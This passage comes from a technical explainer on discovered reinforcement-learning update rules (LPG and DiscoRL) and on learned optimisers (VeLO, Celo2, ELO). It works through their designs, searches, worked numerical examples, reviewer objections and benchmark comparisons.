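| Tabular grid worlds | Collect good objects and avoid bad ones; starting positions stay the same throughout a lifetime | Table | At most 50 to 2,000 steps | 3 million |
| Random grid worlds | The same, but objects change position in every episode | Small neural network | At most 50 to 2,000 steps | 30 million |
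| Delayed chains | The first of many two-way choices determines a reward at the end | Table, or a small network in one variant | 5 to 50 steps | 1 to 2 million |

In the grid worlds, each type of object has a reward, a probability of ending the episode, and a probability of reappearing after the agent collects it. The "sparse" tabular world is a 13 × 13 grid with one object worth +1 and one worth −1, and collecting either ends the episode. The "longer horizon" world has two good objects that rarely reappear and five bad ones that usually end the episode, and an episode can last 2,000 steps. In some lifetimes the agent collects an object by walking onto it, and in others it needs a separate action, so it has either 9 or 18 actions.

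The delayed chains isolate long-term credit assignment. The agent's first action determines whether it receives a reward of 1 or −1 at the end of the episode. Two variants add random rewards of 1 and −1 along the way, independent of the agent's actions. In another variant, the agent observes 22 binary digits, 20 of which are noise.

These chains show why the rule needs predictions. The LSTM processes a 50-step chain 20 steps at a time, so the piece that contains the first action contains no reward. The rule can still give credit to that action, but only by bootstrapping. In the final piece, the target $\hat y$ can mark the states that lead to a good reward. When the agent later passes through the middle piece, the prediction for the state just after that piece already carries the mark, and the rule can pass it further back. After a few repetitions, the mark reaches the states that follow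 the first action. Nobody programmed this procedure into LPG, so the outer loop had to find it, or something that did the same job, to score well on long episodes.

Oh and colleagues ran 960 lifetimes in parallel, totaling about 10 billion time-steps. Each agent's lifetime lasted between roughly 800 and 23,000 updates, while the outer loop computed each meta-gradient over only five updates. It used A2C to do this, so it also trained conventional value functions to make the meta-gradients less noisy, but LPG never received those values.

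### Keeping the search stable

Searches for LPG broke down easily. Early on, the rule was almost random and tended to push agents' parameters out of range or make their policies deterministic, which made the meta-gradients explode. The search therefore restarted any lifetime in which the agent's policy had become deterministic. These restarts happened a few times at the beginning and stopped as the rule improved.

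The researchers also added four terms to the plain meta-gradient, written g here:

$$g+\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\nabla_\eta\big(\beta_0\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)+\beta_1\,\mathcal{H}(y)-\beta_2\,\hat\pi^2-\beta_3\,\|\hat y\|^2\big)\,\big]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, which is high when probability is spread evenly and zero when one option has all of it. The terms with $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ favour rules whose agents keep some variety in their actions and prediction vectors. The terms with $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ penalise large outputs, which would change the agent too abruptly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer adds an entropy bonus to each agent's objective. Here the bonus shapes η instead, so the finished rule tends to keep its agents' behaviour varied without an entropy term in their update.

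The agents' settings were another source of instability. Suppose the learning rate, relative to the best rate for each environment, is twice as high in environment A as in environment B. The best $\hat\pi$ for A is then half as large as the best one for B. LPG cannot distinguish between the two environments, so A's meta-gradient would push LPG's outputs down while B's would push them up. Tuning the learning rates beforehand cannot fix this, because the best rates change as the rule changes.

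The remedy was to search for the best rule given the best settings for each environment:

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta\;\text{mean}_{\,\mathcal{E}}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\text{mean}_{\,\theta_0}\;G(\theta_N)$$

The symbol α stands for the agent's learning rate together with the coefficient $\alpha_y$. A bandit algorithm, which treats each combination of settings as one arm of a slot machine, chooses α at the start of every lifetime. The probability of choosing a combination is proportional to

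$$\exp\left(\frac{R+\rho/\sqrt{n}}{\tau}\right)$$

where R is the average final return over the last ten lifetimes with that combination in that environment, n is how many lifetimes have used it, ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1. If two combinations have average returns of 0.8 and 0.7 after 100 lifetimes each, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely to come up. If the one with 0.7 has had only 4 lifetimes, its bonus is 0.1 instead of 0.02, and the two are almost equally likely.

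The bandit needs many lifetimes in the same environment, so it works only during the search. Anyone who uses the finished rule on a new problem has to choose the learning rate and $\alpha_y$ by hand, as with PPO or A2C.

To test these devices, the team removed them one at a time and tracked the average return over the 15 training environments. One version had no entropy term for the predictions, another had no penalties on large outputs, and a third kept each environment's hyperparameters fixed. A fourth did not require the entries of y to form a probability distribution and used squared distance instead of the divergence. All four did worse than the full version, and their training tended to be very unstable.

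### Does it matter that the rule chooses the prediction?

The most informative comparison is with LPG-V, a version that learns only $\hat\pi$. Its agents train an ordinary value function with TD(λ), a standard method that blends short and long bootstrapped targets. LPG-V trained smoothly even without the regularisers, but the resulting rule was much worse than LPG's. On the training environments, with 64 random seeds, LPG outperformed A2C in most cases, while LPG-V was not clearly better than A2C.

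LPG thus beat A2C, the hand-designed method that had supplied its meta-gradients. A successful search should at least match A2C here, because LPG can represent A2C and the search optimised LPG for these environments. The gap between LPG and LPG-V is more informative, since both had the same training set. Letting the search determine the prediction improved the result, even though it made the search harder.

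An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Oh and colleagues questioned the comparison. LPG had been carefully tuned, and the reviewer expected a value function in the same design to do worse unless LPG-V had been tuned as much. The researchers had in fact tuned LPG-V both with and without the stabilising devices and used the best version. But they compared the two on the training environments, so the result cannot show whether LPG's extra freedom gives it a better general way of learning or lets it fit those environments more closely.

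### What the predictions contain

To find out what the agents were predicting, Oh and colleagues fixed an agent's policy in a new grid world and let LPG update only the predictions. Some entries of y became large near objects with positive rewards, and these large values spread to neighbouring states, much as true values would.

The researchers measured how much information about value the prediction vector y contained. They generated predictions in many grid worlds with a discount of 0.995 and trained a small network to compute the true values from y alone, both for that discount and for lower ones down to 0.9. They trained another network to do the same from the single value that TD(λ) had learned at 0.995. On ten grid worlds that neither network had trained on, the network using y was almost as accurate as the one using the TD(λ) value at a discount of 0.995. At lower discounts, only the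 network using y remained accurate.

An agent that stores only one discounted value cannot always tell near rewards from distant ones. With a discount of 0.995, a reward of 1 that is 10 steps away is worth about 0.95, and so are two rewards of 1 that are both 148 steps away. With a discount of 0.9, the near reward is worth 0.35 and the distant pair almost nothing. LPG's agents kept enough information to distinguish near from distant rewards, although the search's objective did not include values at several discounts.

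The experiment shows that y contains information about different horizons, but not that the rule uses it. The small network compresses each prediction into one number before the LSTM receives it, so this information can influence the policy only to the extent that the compression preserves it.

The same reviewer's main objection was also based on the compression. A temporal-difference update needs the reward, the discount, and the values of the current and next states. LPG receives the same reward and discount, with a single number in place of each value. The reviewer argued that this design almost forces the predictions to become values, so the paper was closer to rediscovering reinforcement learning than to discovering something new. The results on y partly support this view, since the vector does encode something very close to a value function. But many different learning methods forecast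 future reward, and some of them, such as distributional methods and TD(λ), perform quite differently from each other. There is good evidence that a search can arrive at value-like predictions and bootstrapping by itself, and that the predictions it finds contain more information than a standard value function. It is still unknown whether they contain anything unrelated to future reward.

### Convergence without a proof

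In ordinary tabular temporal-difference learning, the predictions provably converge to the expected return. Nobody has a convergence proof for LPG. The search rewarded only the agents' performance, so LPG's predictions could in principle cycle forever or grow without limit.

Oh and colleagues tested this directly by starting with two different random sets of predictions, $y_0$ and $y_1$, in the same grid world and updating both with LPG. Averaged over 128 grid worlds, the divergence between the two sets fell until they were almost identical. So in these grid worlds, at least, the predictions came to depend on the environment and the policy, and no longer on the random starting point.

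This is good evidence that LPG's predictions have a stable meaning in the kind of environment where the search took place. It does not cover Atari games, where a large network shares its weights between states and the policy keeps changing. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* also acknowledges that strong theoretical guarantees of robustness are hard to obtain for LPG, unlike for the more restricted LPO, and this matters for predicting how an agent will turn out.

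### From toy environments to Atari

LPG attracted the most attention for its results on 57 Atari games. The search had used only grid worlds and chains, most of them simple enough for the agent to be just a table. In Atari, the agent was a network with three convolutional layers for processing images, and it still ended training above human level on 14 games. LPG did worse than A2C overall, though it beat A2C on a few games, such as Tutankham. It learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a mediocre policy in Yars' Revenge.

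These scores are from 2020, and larger rules have since beaten them, notably DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report outperforms many existing algorithms on several benchmarks. The search for LPG took about a day on 16 TPU cores, whereas Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that the largest version of DiscoRL took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of a later generation.

The Atari test was not a pure test of transfer, because two of the 57 games, Breakout and Boxing, were used to select the discovered rule and the hyperparameters. Atari therefore had some influence on the choice of rule, though none on the meta-gradients. Each game had only three runs, and the comparison with earlier algorithms is approximate because they used different networks and image processing.

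For Atari, the researchers also added a hand-written baseline, $f_\theta(s)$, to the rule the search had produced. The agent learns to predict $\hat\pi$ from the state alone, then subtracts this prediction from $\hat\pi$ before the policy update. If the rule returned 6 for one action in some state and 4 for another, the plain update would push both probabilities up. With a baseline of 5, the update raises the first and lowers the second. The baseline improved the scores only slightly. It predicts the rule's output instead of the return, so it is not a value function.

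The test did not include robot control or other tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to turn a motor. Another reviewer of the paper by Oh and colleagues asked for an experiment on such tasks because researchers commonly test meta-learned methods on them. The revision did not include one, and the reviewer did not raise the paper's score.

### Which environments helped

Oh and colleagues compared rules from different training sets and found that transfer to Atari improved quickly as the number of toy environments grew. Adding the delayed chains especially helped. They concluded that a small but carefully designed collection might be enough to produce a generally useful rule.

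Jackson and colleagues pointed out that this evidence came from only three training sets, which differed in both the number and the kind of environments, so nobody could tell which had made the difference. They rebuilt LPG as open-source software that needed only 3 hours on a single GPU, and repeated the experiment with the two factors separated. They trained rules on up to 1,024 randomly generated grid worlds and tested them on MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games. Training on more grid worlds led to better overall performance, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the four games. The design of the worlds also mattered, as five hand-made grid worlds from the 2020 study produced a better rule than 64 random ones. Automatically selecting useful training worlds improved transfer further, but the resulting rule still performed worse on Atari than the best hand-designed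 algorithms.

People therefore now shape the rule by choosing its training environments instead of writing it. Including delayed rewards, for example, or worlds where most objects end the episode, influences what the rule becomes good at. Oh and his co-authors recognised that a rule may also pick up unintended biases from these environments. They expected this risk to be small for LPG, because it receives so little information about each environment beyond the rewards, but thought that removing such biases would need more work.

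## DiscoRL: a rule discovered across 103 environments

Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) played Atari passably, but A2C still beat it overall. In October 2025, five of LPG's seven designers and four new colleagues at Google DeepMind published a successor, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. DiscoRL keeps LPG's central idea, that the search determines what the agent's predictions mean, but Oh and colleagues ran the search on full-scale games instead of grid worlds and chains. They produced two rules, each named after the number of environments in its search. Disco57 came from 57 Atari games, and Disco103 came from those games plus 46 other environments.

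Google DeepMind's code repository, *DiscoRL* (2025), contains the final weights of Disco103 and code for training agents with it and searching for new rules. Several outsiders have used this code to rebuild or rerun the rule. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, compared a PyTorch version with the original on identical inputs and found that their outputs differed by at most about 0.0016%.

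### What the agent outputs

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* article, lists five outputs. *disco-torch*, an independent PyTorch version of Disco103 by the programmer asystemoffields, gives their sizes, where A is the number of available actions.

| Output | Size | Meaning | Source of its training target |
|---|---|---|---|
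| Policy, π(s) | A | Probability of each action | Meta-network |
| State prediction, y(s) | 600 | None set in advance | Meta-network |
| Action prediction, z(s, a) | A × 600 | None set in advance | Meta-network |
| Action value, q(s, a) | A × 601 | Return to expect after each action | Hand-written formula |
| Next policy, p(s, a) | A × A | The agent's own policy one step after each action | Hand-written formula |

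In a game with 18 actions, this comes to 22,560 numbers for every state, and the agent uses only 18 of them to choose its action. LPG's agents had only a policy and a 30-entry prediction vector for each state. The new vector z lets an agent make separate predictions for turning left and turning right. According to Luo, the agent contains a small recurrent network of 128 units that models the effects of actions.

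### From experience to targets

The agent plays and stores short sequences of experience. In Luo's runs, each sequence holds 29 observations, and therefore 28 transitions between them. Each update uses a batch of these sequences, many from earlier play. With the settings in *disco-torch*, asystemoffields estimates that the agent learns from each sequence about 32 times before discarding it. LPG's agents used each piece of experience once.

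For each time-step in a sequence, the meta-network receives the agent's outputs, the reward and an end-of-episode signal, and it first compresses these inputs. In the layout asystemoffields describes, two small networks reduce the 600-entry prediction vectors to one number each, as in LPG, and another reduces nine numbers about each action to two. A 256-unit LSTM then processes the sequence backwards, as LPG's did.

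The LSTM's output goes to three final layers. Two produce the targets $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, each with 600 entries per time-step, which is enough to correct z for the action the agent took but not for the other actions. The third produces one number per action, and these numbers determine the target policy $\hat\pi$. This layer applies the same weights to every action, so the rule can train an agent with 3 actions or 18. The meta-network has about 754,000 weights.

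The agent then changes its parameters to reduce a loss, which *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* gives in simplified form as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}+\sum_{x\in\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}}D(\hat x,\,x_\theta)\Big]$$

The sum covers the policy and the two learned predictions. D measures how far the agent's output is from its target, like the KL divergence that LPG uses for its predictions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ covers q and p, the two outputs with hand-written targets.

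Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions and the meta-network returns a target policy of (0.8, 0.2). The divergence is about 0.19. With a step size of 1, gradient descent raises the first action's score by 0.3 and lowers the other's by 0.3, raising the first action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.65. If the target stays the same, further updates move the probability towards 0.8 and then stop. LPG's policy output adjusts the probability without setting a target, so repeating the same positive output would drive the probability towards 1.

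The developers argue that a search over targets covers strictly more rules than a search over scalar losses. In the worked example from the first section, for instance, the temporal-difference rule moves V(S) from 0 towards 2.8 and leaves the next state's value, V(S′) = 2, unchanged. Using gradient descent to minimise the square of that 2.8 gap would also lower V(S′), distorting the later prediction to fit the earlier one. A rule that returns targets avoids this because the agent treats each target as a fixed number during the update.

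### A memory that lasts a lifetime

DiscoRL also contains a second recurrent network, with 128 units, which LPG lacked. At each update it receives averages over the whole batch of experience, and it keeps its memory from the agent's first update to its last. It controls a gate, a set of multipliers that scale how much each of the 256 units in the meta-network's LSTM contributes to the targets.

The same sequence of play can therefore lead to different targets early and late in an agent's lifetime, or for two agents with identical parameters but different histories. Reproducing an update requires this memory as well as the published weights. In a small catching game, resetting the memory after every update sharply narrowed the range of reward sizes at which Luo's agents could learn.

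### What people still designed

LPG's agent had no conventional value function, but DiscoRL brings it back alongside the learned predictions. The target for q comes from Retrace, a formula published in 2016 that adds up recorded rewards and bootstraps from the agent's values. Because stored sequences come from older versions of the agent, Retrace gives less weight to later events when the current policy would rarely have chosen the recorded actions. The discount in Luo's runs is 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 74% of its size.

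People also designed the way q represents a value. The agent spreads probability over 601 points, at whole numbers from −300 to 300. Before computing the loss, the program compresses the target x with

$$f(x)=\text{sgn}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\right)+0.001\,x$$

where sgn(x) is the sign of x. A target of 2.8 becomes about 0.95, so the program puts 95% of the weight on the point 1 and 5% on the point 0. A target of 1,000 becomes about 31.6, which lies between the points 31 and 32. In this way the 601 points can represent returns up to about 58,700. The value loss is

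$$\mathcal{L}_q=-c_v\sum_j w_j\log p_j$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on point j, $p_j$ the probability that the agent gives it, and $c_v$ a coefficient that an engineer sets.

The optimiser is a version of Adam. According to asystemoffields, it limits each weight's scaled step to between −1 and 1, then multiplies it by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.01, no weight can move by more than 0.01 in one update. The agent also keeps a slowly changing copy of itself. After each update, the copy's weights become a mix of 90% old copy and 10% current weights. Such copies are a standard way to keep bootstrapped targets from shifting too quickly.

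The structure of the agent, the 600 entries in y and z, the form of the loss and the method for training the meta-network were also designed by hand. The search determined what y and z predict and how to compute the targets for them and for the policy. An engineer can still use q as an ordinary forecast of return, but the policy moves towards $\hat\pi$, so a sensible value estimate doesn't explain why an action is becoming more likely.

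### The search

At the start, the meta-network has random weights and is useless as a learning rule. Gaspard, who followed the same procedure on a much smaller scale, found that agents trained by an untrained network scored almost the same as random play on generated games. To improve the meta-network, Oh and colleagues had a large population of agents share it while each agent trained in a single environment. There were 128 agents for Disco57 and 206 for Disco103, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, or two per environment in the larger search.

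After a window of agent updates, the outer loop evaluates the updated agents and adjusts the meta-network with a meta-gradient averaged over the population. Because the window covers only part of an agent's lifetime, the search can suffer from the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues described.

This evaluation requires extra play, which accounted for 43 million of the 224.8 million steps in Gaspard's search. He also capped the size of each agent's meta-gradient before combining them, which stops one unstable agent from dominating the update.

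Gaspard gives the lifetimes of DiscoRL's agents as 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, while LPG's longest was 30 million. Mixing lifetimes exposes the meta-network to short and long training runs and to agents at many stages of training.

Running hundreds of such agents took considerable engineering. Oh and colleagues made the agents, environments and outer loop deterministic and saved their state regularly, so they could resume after a hardware failure and repeat a run exactly. To save memory and time, they used gradient checkpointing and the mixed-mode differentiation of Kemaev and colleagues, did some of the arithmetic at lower precision, and moved parameters out of the chips' memory when the computation was not using them.

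According to the same paper notes, the search for Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPUv3 cores. The search for Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores, a figure that Luo and Gaspard also give. The two searches used 65,536 and 122,880 core-hours, respectively. The best version of Disco57 emerged after about 600 million steps per game, which Gaspard converts to 34.2 billion steps in total. An ordinary Atari experiment with one agent lasts 200 million steps, so the search used only about as much play as three experiments per game. Counting steps leaves out the computation for the meta-gradients and any earlier experiments the researchers needed to make the method work.

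### Results on training environments and unseen ones

The developers tested both rules on six benchmarks. Atari57 consists of classic console games, ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which players gather resources and make tools, NetHack is a long and complicated dungeon game, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes into place.

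"Unseen" means that the benchmark was not used to train the rule, although agents still train in it from scratch. The results below come from *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, and the division into training and unseen environments comes from the developers' project page.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari57 | Training set; ahead of published hand-designed rules | Training set; similar to Disco57 |
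| ProcGen | Unseen; ahead of published methods | Training set; better than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | Unseen | Training set; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter | Unseen; competitive | Unseen; human level |
| NetHack | Unseen; third on a 2021 leaderboard | Unseen; better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban | Unseen | Unseen; close to the best result, and better than Disco57 |

On Atari, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86. This measure averages the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme results cannot dominate it. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play is 0 and a human reference player is 1. If 13.86 is on that scale, agents trained with Disco57 typically beat random play by almost 14 times as much as the human did. Disco57 also needed less running time than MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan.

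The Atari result shows that the search worked, but it is weak evidence that the rule generalises, because the search optimised the rule for these games. The hand-designed competitors had a similar but less direct advantage, since their inventors spent years testing ideas on Atari.

ProcGen gives better evidence for Disco57 because the search used none of ProcGen's games, and the rule still beat the published methods in the developers' comparison. On NetHack, it placed third on the leaderboard of the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack competition without extra hand-written rewards or subtasks for the game. That is a strong result for a general method, though the leaderboard does not include newer systems. On Crafter, Disco57 was only competitive, while Disco103 reached human level. Disco103 also came close to MuZero's performance on Sokoban.

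The developers ran all of these tests themselves, and the strongest results are in games with a fixed list of actions, not in robot control. Results from outside tests are more mixed. Gaspard found that Disco103 did worse than DQN, a much older hand-designed method, on four of six small tasks. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) found that Disco103 overtook a multi-agent version of PPO in a cooperative navigation task only when training lasted eight times as long.

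### Did more environments make a better rule?

Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the article's main comparison. The gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are unsurprising, because both had been added to the training set. The gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are more informative, because neither search included them. Oh and colleagues conclude that the discovered rule improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience.

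Comparing the two rules cannot separate these causes, because the second search used more environments, new kinds of task and almost twice as many core-hours. Jackson and colleagues had raised a similar objection to the evidence on LPG's training sets.

The extra computation went mostly to covering more environments. Disco57 used about 1,150 core-hours per environment and Disco103 about 1,190, while the number of agents per environment fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2. Disco103 also performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari, even though the same meta-network had to serve 46 other environments, so making the rule more general had no obvious drawback.

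Oh and colleagues also report that the rule works for agents with many more parameters, and much more training data, than the agents in the search. Differentiating through a large agent's updates takes much more compute than training the agent, so it helps that researchers can search with small agents and use the resulting rule on larger ones.

### What the predictions encode

The analysis of LPG had left open whether a search would find predictions of anything besides future reward. An analysis of Disco57 reported that its predictions, y and z, had come to represent events a moderate time ahead. They often spiked before important events such as large rewards, and they also contained information about the future entropy of the agent's policy.

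Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent's policy spreads probability across actions. With four equally likely actions, it is about 1.39, using the natural logarithm as is common. If one action has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it drops to about 0.17. A value function does not provide this information. Two states can have the same expected return even though one leads to a series of states where the policy strongly favors a single action, and the other leads to a state where several actions have similar probabilities.

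According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the new predictions also responded to different parts of the screen than the ones that mattered most for the policy and value estimate. This supports the view that y and z complement the value function instead of copying it.

The developers also tested whether the rule uses the agent's predictions. When they altered the predictions for later time-steps, the targets for earlier ones changed strongly, so the rule had developed its own form of bootstrapping. The corresponding experiment on LPG had not tested this. The result doesn't establish which information in the predictions matters. It could be information about coming rewards, about entropy, or about something nobody has identified. Nobody has a full account of what each learned signal represents.

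Luo points out that this analysis concerned Disco57. Disco103 came from a different set of environments, so its 600-entry vectors may not carry the same information. Google DeepMind released weights only for Disco103, so outsiders can examine the stronger rule but cannot repeat the developers' analysis of Disco57.

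## Learned optimisers: networks that turn gradients into weight changes

DiscoRL's meta-network supplies the targets, but a hand-written version of Adam still turns the gradients into weight changes. A learned optimiser replaces Adam and keeps the hand-written loss. Most research on learned optimisers concerns supervised learning, such as classifying images or predicting the next word, where the loss directly measures success. Researchers in this area call the outer-loop search "meta-training".

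### From a gradient to a weight change

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of its gradient g, and v, of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction for the first few steps, its update is

$$m\leftarrow 0.9\,m+0.1\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow 0.999\,v+0.001\,g^2,\qquad \Delta\theta=-\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where α is the learning rate. Suppose m is 0.2, v is 0.04 and the new gradient is 0.4. Then m rises to 0.22 and v to 0.04012, so the ratio m/√v is about 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight falls by about 0.0011. If all the gradients had been 100 times as large, the step would be the same, because the division cancels their scale.

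A learned optimiser replaces this fixed division with a small neural network. Several recent optimisers build on a 2022 design described in *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026). The design works as follows for each weight.

1. The program updates three running averages of the gradient, where Adam has one. They cover roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. The program also averages the squared gradients, both for the weight itself and for its row and column in the weight matrix.
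2. From these averages it computes most of the network's 39 inputs. Three of them are the gradient averages divided by √v, so the inputs include Adam's own ratio. Others are the weight's current value and eleven numbers that encode how many steps have passed.
3. The program rescales the gradient-based inputs so that their typical size across the weight matrix is 1.
4. A network with fewer than 200 weights of its own turns the inputs into two outputs, a direction d and a magnitude k.
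5. The weight changes by −0.001 × d × exp(0.001k).

With d = 1.1 and k = 0, the weight falls by 0.0011, as it did under Adam. Raising k to 700 roughly doubles the step. The exponential lets the network produce very large or very small steps without extreme outputs.

The same small network serves every weight, so it can train a model of any size. It could imitate Adam by passing on a single input, but it can also combine the inputs in ways that nobody specified. For example, when the 10-step average of the gradient is positive and the 1,000-step average is negative, Adam follows the recent average. The learned network might take a smaller step or follow the older trend, depending on what led to lower losses in meta-training. The extra averages take up memory, so Celo2 stores about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, while Adam stores three.

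### VeLO and the limits of scale

The 2016 optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues ran an LSTM for every weight, so enlarging the LSTM adds computation for every weight. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), short for "versatile learned optimiser", divides the work between two levels. A 512-unit LSTM handles each weight matrix. It receives the training loss, the fraction of training completed and summary statistics about the matrix. It outputs the weights of a tiny network, with four units per layer, which then updates each weight in the matrix. The LSTMs for different matrices also share a common signal. Because a model has far fewer matrices than weights, the large LSTM runs much less often than the tiny network.

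Meta-training VeLO took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The tasks included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers. Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies over complete training runs and scored VeLO by the final training loss, which avoids the bias of using short windows of training.

VeLO was tested on 83 small tasks, similar to those in meta-training, against Adam with a tuned learning rate. VeLO had no settings to tune. To match the loss that VeLO reached after 10,000 steps, Adam needed more than 10,000 steps on every task, more than 40,000 on about half of the tasks and more than 160,000 on 14%.

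VeLO needs to know the total number of training steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) notes, so that it can estimate how much training remains. VeLO was meta-trained to minimise only the final loss, so the loss may stall or even rise partway through a run. Engineers therefore can't treat a rising loss as a clear sign of a fault.

The speed-ups did not carry over to large language models. According to Moudgil and colleagues, VeLO's meta-training used about ten times as much computation as training GPT-3, yet VeLO failed to generalise to models with more than 600 million parameters. It also did poorly in reinforcement learning.

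### Why long runs and large models cause trouble

Every imperfect update changes the weights from which the next update starts, so errors build up over a run. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, say this is why later steps are more likely to diverge. An optimiser trained only on short runs has had little chance to learn to avoid this. On longer runs, some of its inputs may also take unfamiliar values. In the 2022 design, one of the eleven step inputs is tanh(t/100,000), where t is the number of steps so far. It is 0.02 after 2,000 steps and 0.46 after 50,000, so a network trained only on runs of up to 2,000 steps has never received the larger value.

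Celo2 reduces the network's role. The network has no step inputs and no magnitude output, and the engineer chooses the learning rate and its schedule, as with Adam. The program also rescales the network's outputs for each weight matrix to a fixed typical size. If the network returns 3 and 4 for two weights, the rescaled values are about 0.85 and 1.13, and raw outputs of 300 and 400 would give the same result. Larger raw outputs alone therefore cannot make the updates explode when the model being trained is of unfamiliar size.

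On a language model with 30 million parameters, this normalisation lowered the loss on unseen text from 3.96 to 3.81. During meta-training, Moudgil and colleagues also multiplied the small networks' starting weights by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000, so that the optimiser was trained on gradients of many scales. This step made a larger difference than the normalisation, as the loss was 4.42 without it.

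Celo2 also borrows an operation from Muon, a hand-designed optimiser from 2024 that treats each weight matrix as a whole. The operation, called orthogonalisation, evens out the strength of the different directions in an update. For example, it turns

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{into approximately}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second direction, which was 100 times weaker than the first, now has equal weight. In Celo2's language-model runs, Adam still trains the embeddings, the tables that convert pieces of text into lists of numbers.

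Meta-training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, all using images of 8 × 8 pixels. The outer loop used persistent evolution strategies, which revise the optimiser every 50 steps instead of waiting for the end of a run. They keep a running total of earlier random disturbances so that the gradient estimate still includes their delayed effects.

Huang and colleagues kept the same kind of small tasks but changed which parts of a run the optimiser trains on. Meta-training usually starts every run from random weights, so it uses much of its computation on early steps that the optimiser soon handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the state of a run at its lowest loss, just before progress stalls or the run diverges, and then starts 80% of later runs from a saved state.

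On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because the optimiser faced the hardest stages before it could handle the easy ones. ELO therefore begins by imitating a hand-designed expert, either AdamW or Muon. (AdamW is Adam with an extra step that shrinks the weights slightly at each update.) The model being trained moves by a mixture of the two proposed updates. If the expert proposes a change of −0.010 and the learned optimiser −0.030, then a quarter of the way through meta-training the weight changes by

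$$0.75\times(-0.010)+0.25\times(-0.030)=-0.015$$

The expert's share falls to zero by the end, so the optimiser can improve on it.

ELO helped most with a plain per-weight network like the 2022 design. When that network trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, a standard image-classification task, ELO raised the transformer's accuracy from 32.1% to 75.2%. With Celo2, which was already stable, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.4%.

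### Recombining past gradients

A third remedy limits what kind of update the network can make. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, divide a model's weights into groups of up to 256. For each group, the optimiser stores averages of past gradients over separate periods: the latest step, the two before it, the four before those, and so on. A network then chooses one coefficient for each average:

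$$\Delta\theta=-\sum_h c_h S_h$$

Here $S_h$ is a stored average and $c_h$ is its coefficient, which cannot be negative. Suppose a weight's latest gradient is 2 and its older average is −1. With coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7, the sum is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the weight rises by 0.1, although the latest gradient alone would have lowered it.

Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours and used four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each, in runs of 160 steps. The optimiser then trained BERT-Tiny, a small language model that predicts missing words, for 100,000 steps and ended with a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam.

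This is good evidence that a learned optimiser can remain stable for more than 600 times the length of its meta-training runs, but much weaker evidence that it is better than Adam. Choi and colleagues left Adam at its default settings, and the version that beat Adam still used Adam to train the embeddings and output layer. When the learned optimiser updated every weight, it did worse than Adam (3.89 against 3.82).

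The optimiser's result on the long run also depended on averages that covered many past steps. When they covered only the last 63 steps, the loss was 3.82, about the same as Adam's. The optimiser stored 301 megabytes to cover the full run, compared with 35 for Adam.

### How they compare with AdamW and Muon

Moudgil et al. and Huang et al. provide stronger comparisons because they tuned the hand-designed optimisers too. In the table, "better" means a lower loss on unseen text, or higher accuracy or reward.

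| Task | Learned optimiser | Against tuned AdamW | Against Muon | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 30 million parameters | ELO-Celo2 | Better | Better | Huang and colleagues |
| Language model, 124 million | Celo2 | Better | About equal | Moudgil and colleagues |
| Language model, 124 million | ELO-Celo2 | Better | Better | Huang and colleagues |
| Language model, 1.3 billion | Celo2 | Better | No comparison | Moudgil and colleagues |
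| Language model, 1.3 billion | ELO-Celo2 | Better | Worse | Huang and colleagues |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet | ELO-Celo2 | Better (76.4% against 74.0%) | No comparison | Huang and colleagues |
| Atari-style games | Celo2 | About equal | No comparison | Moudgil and colleagues |

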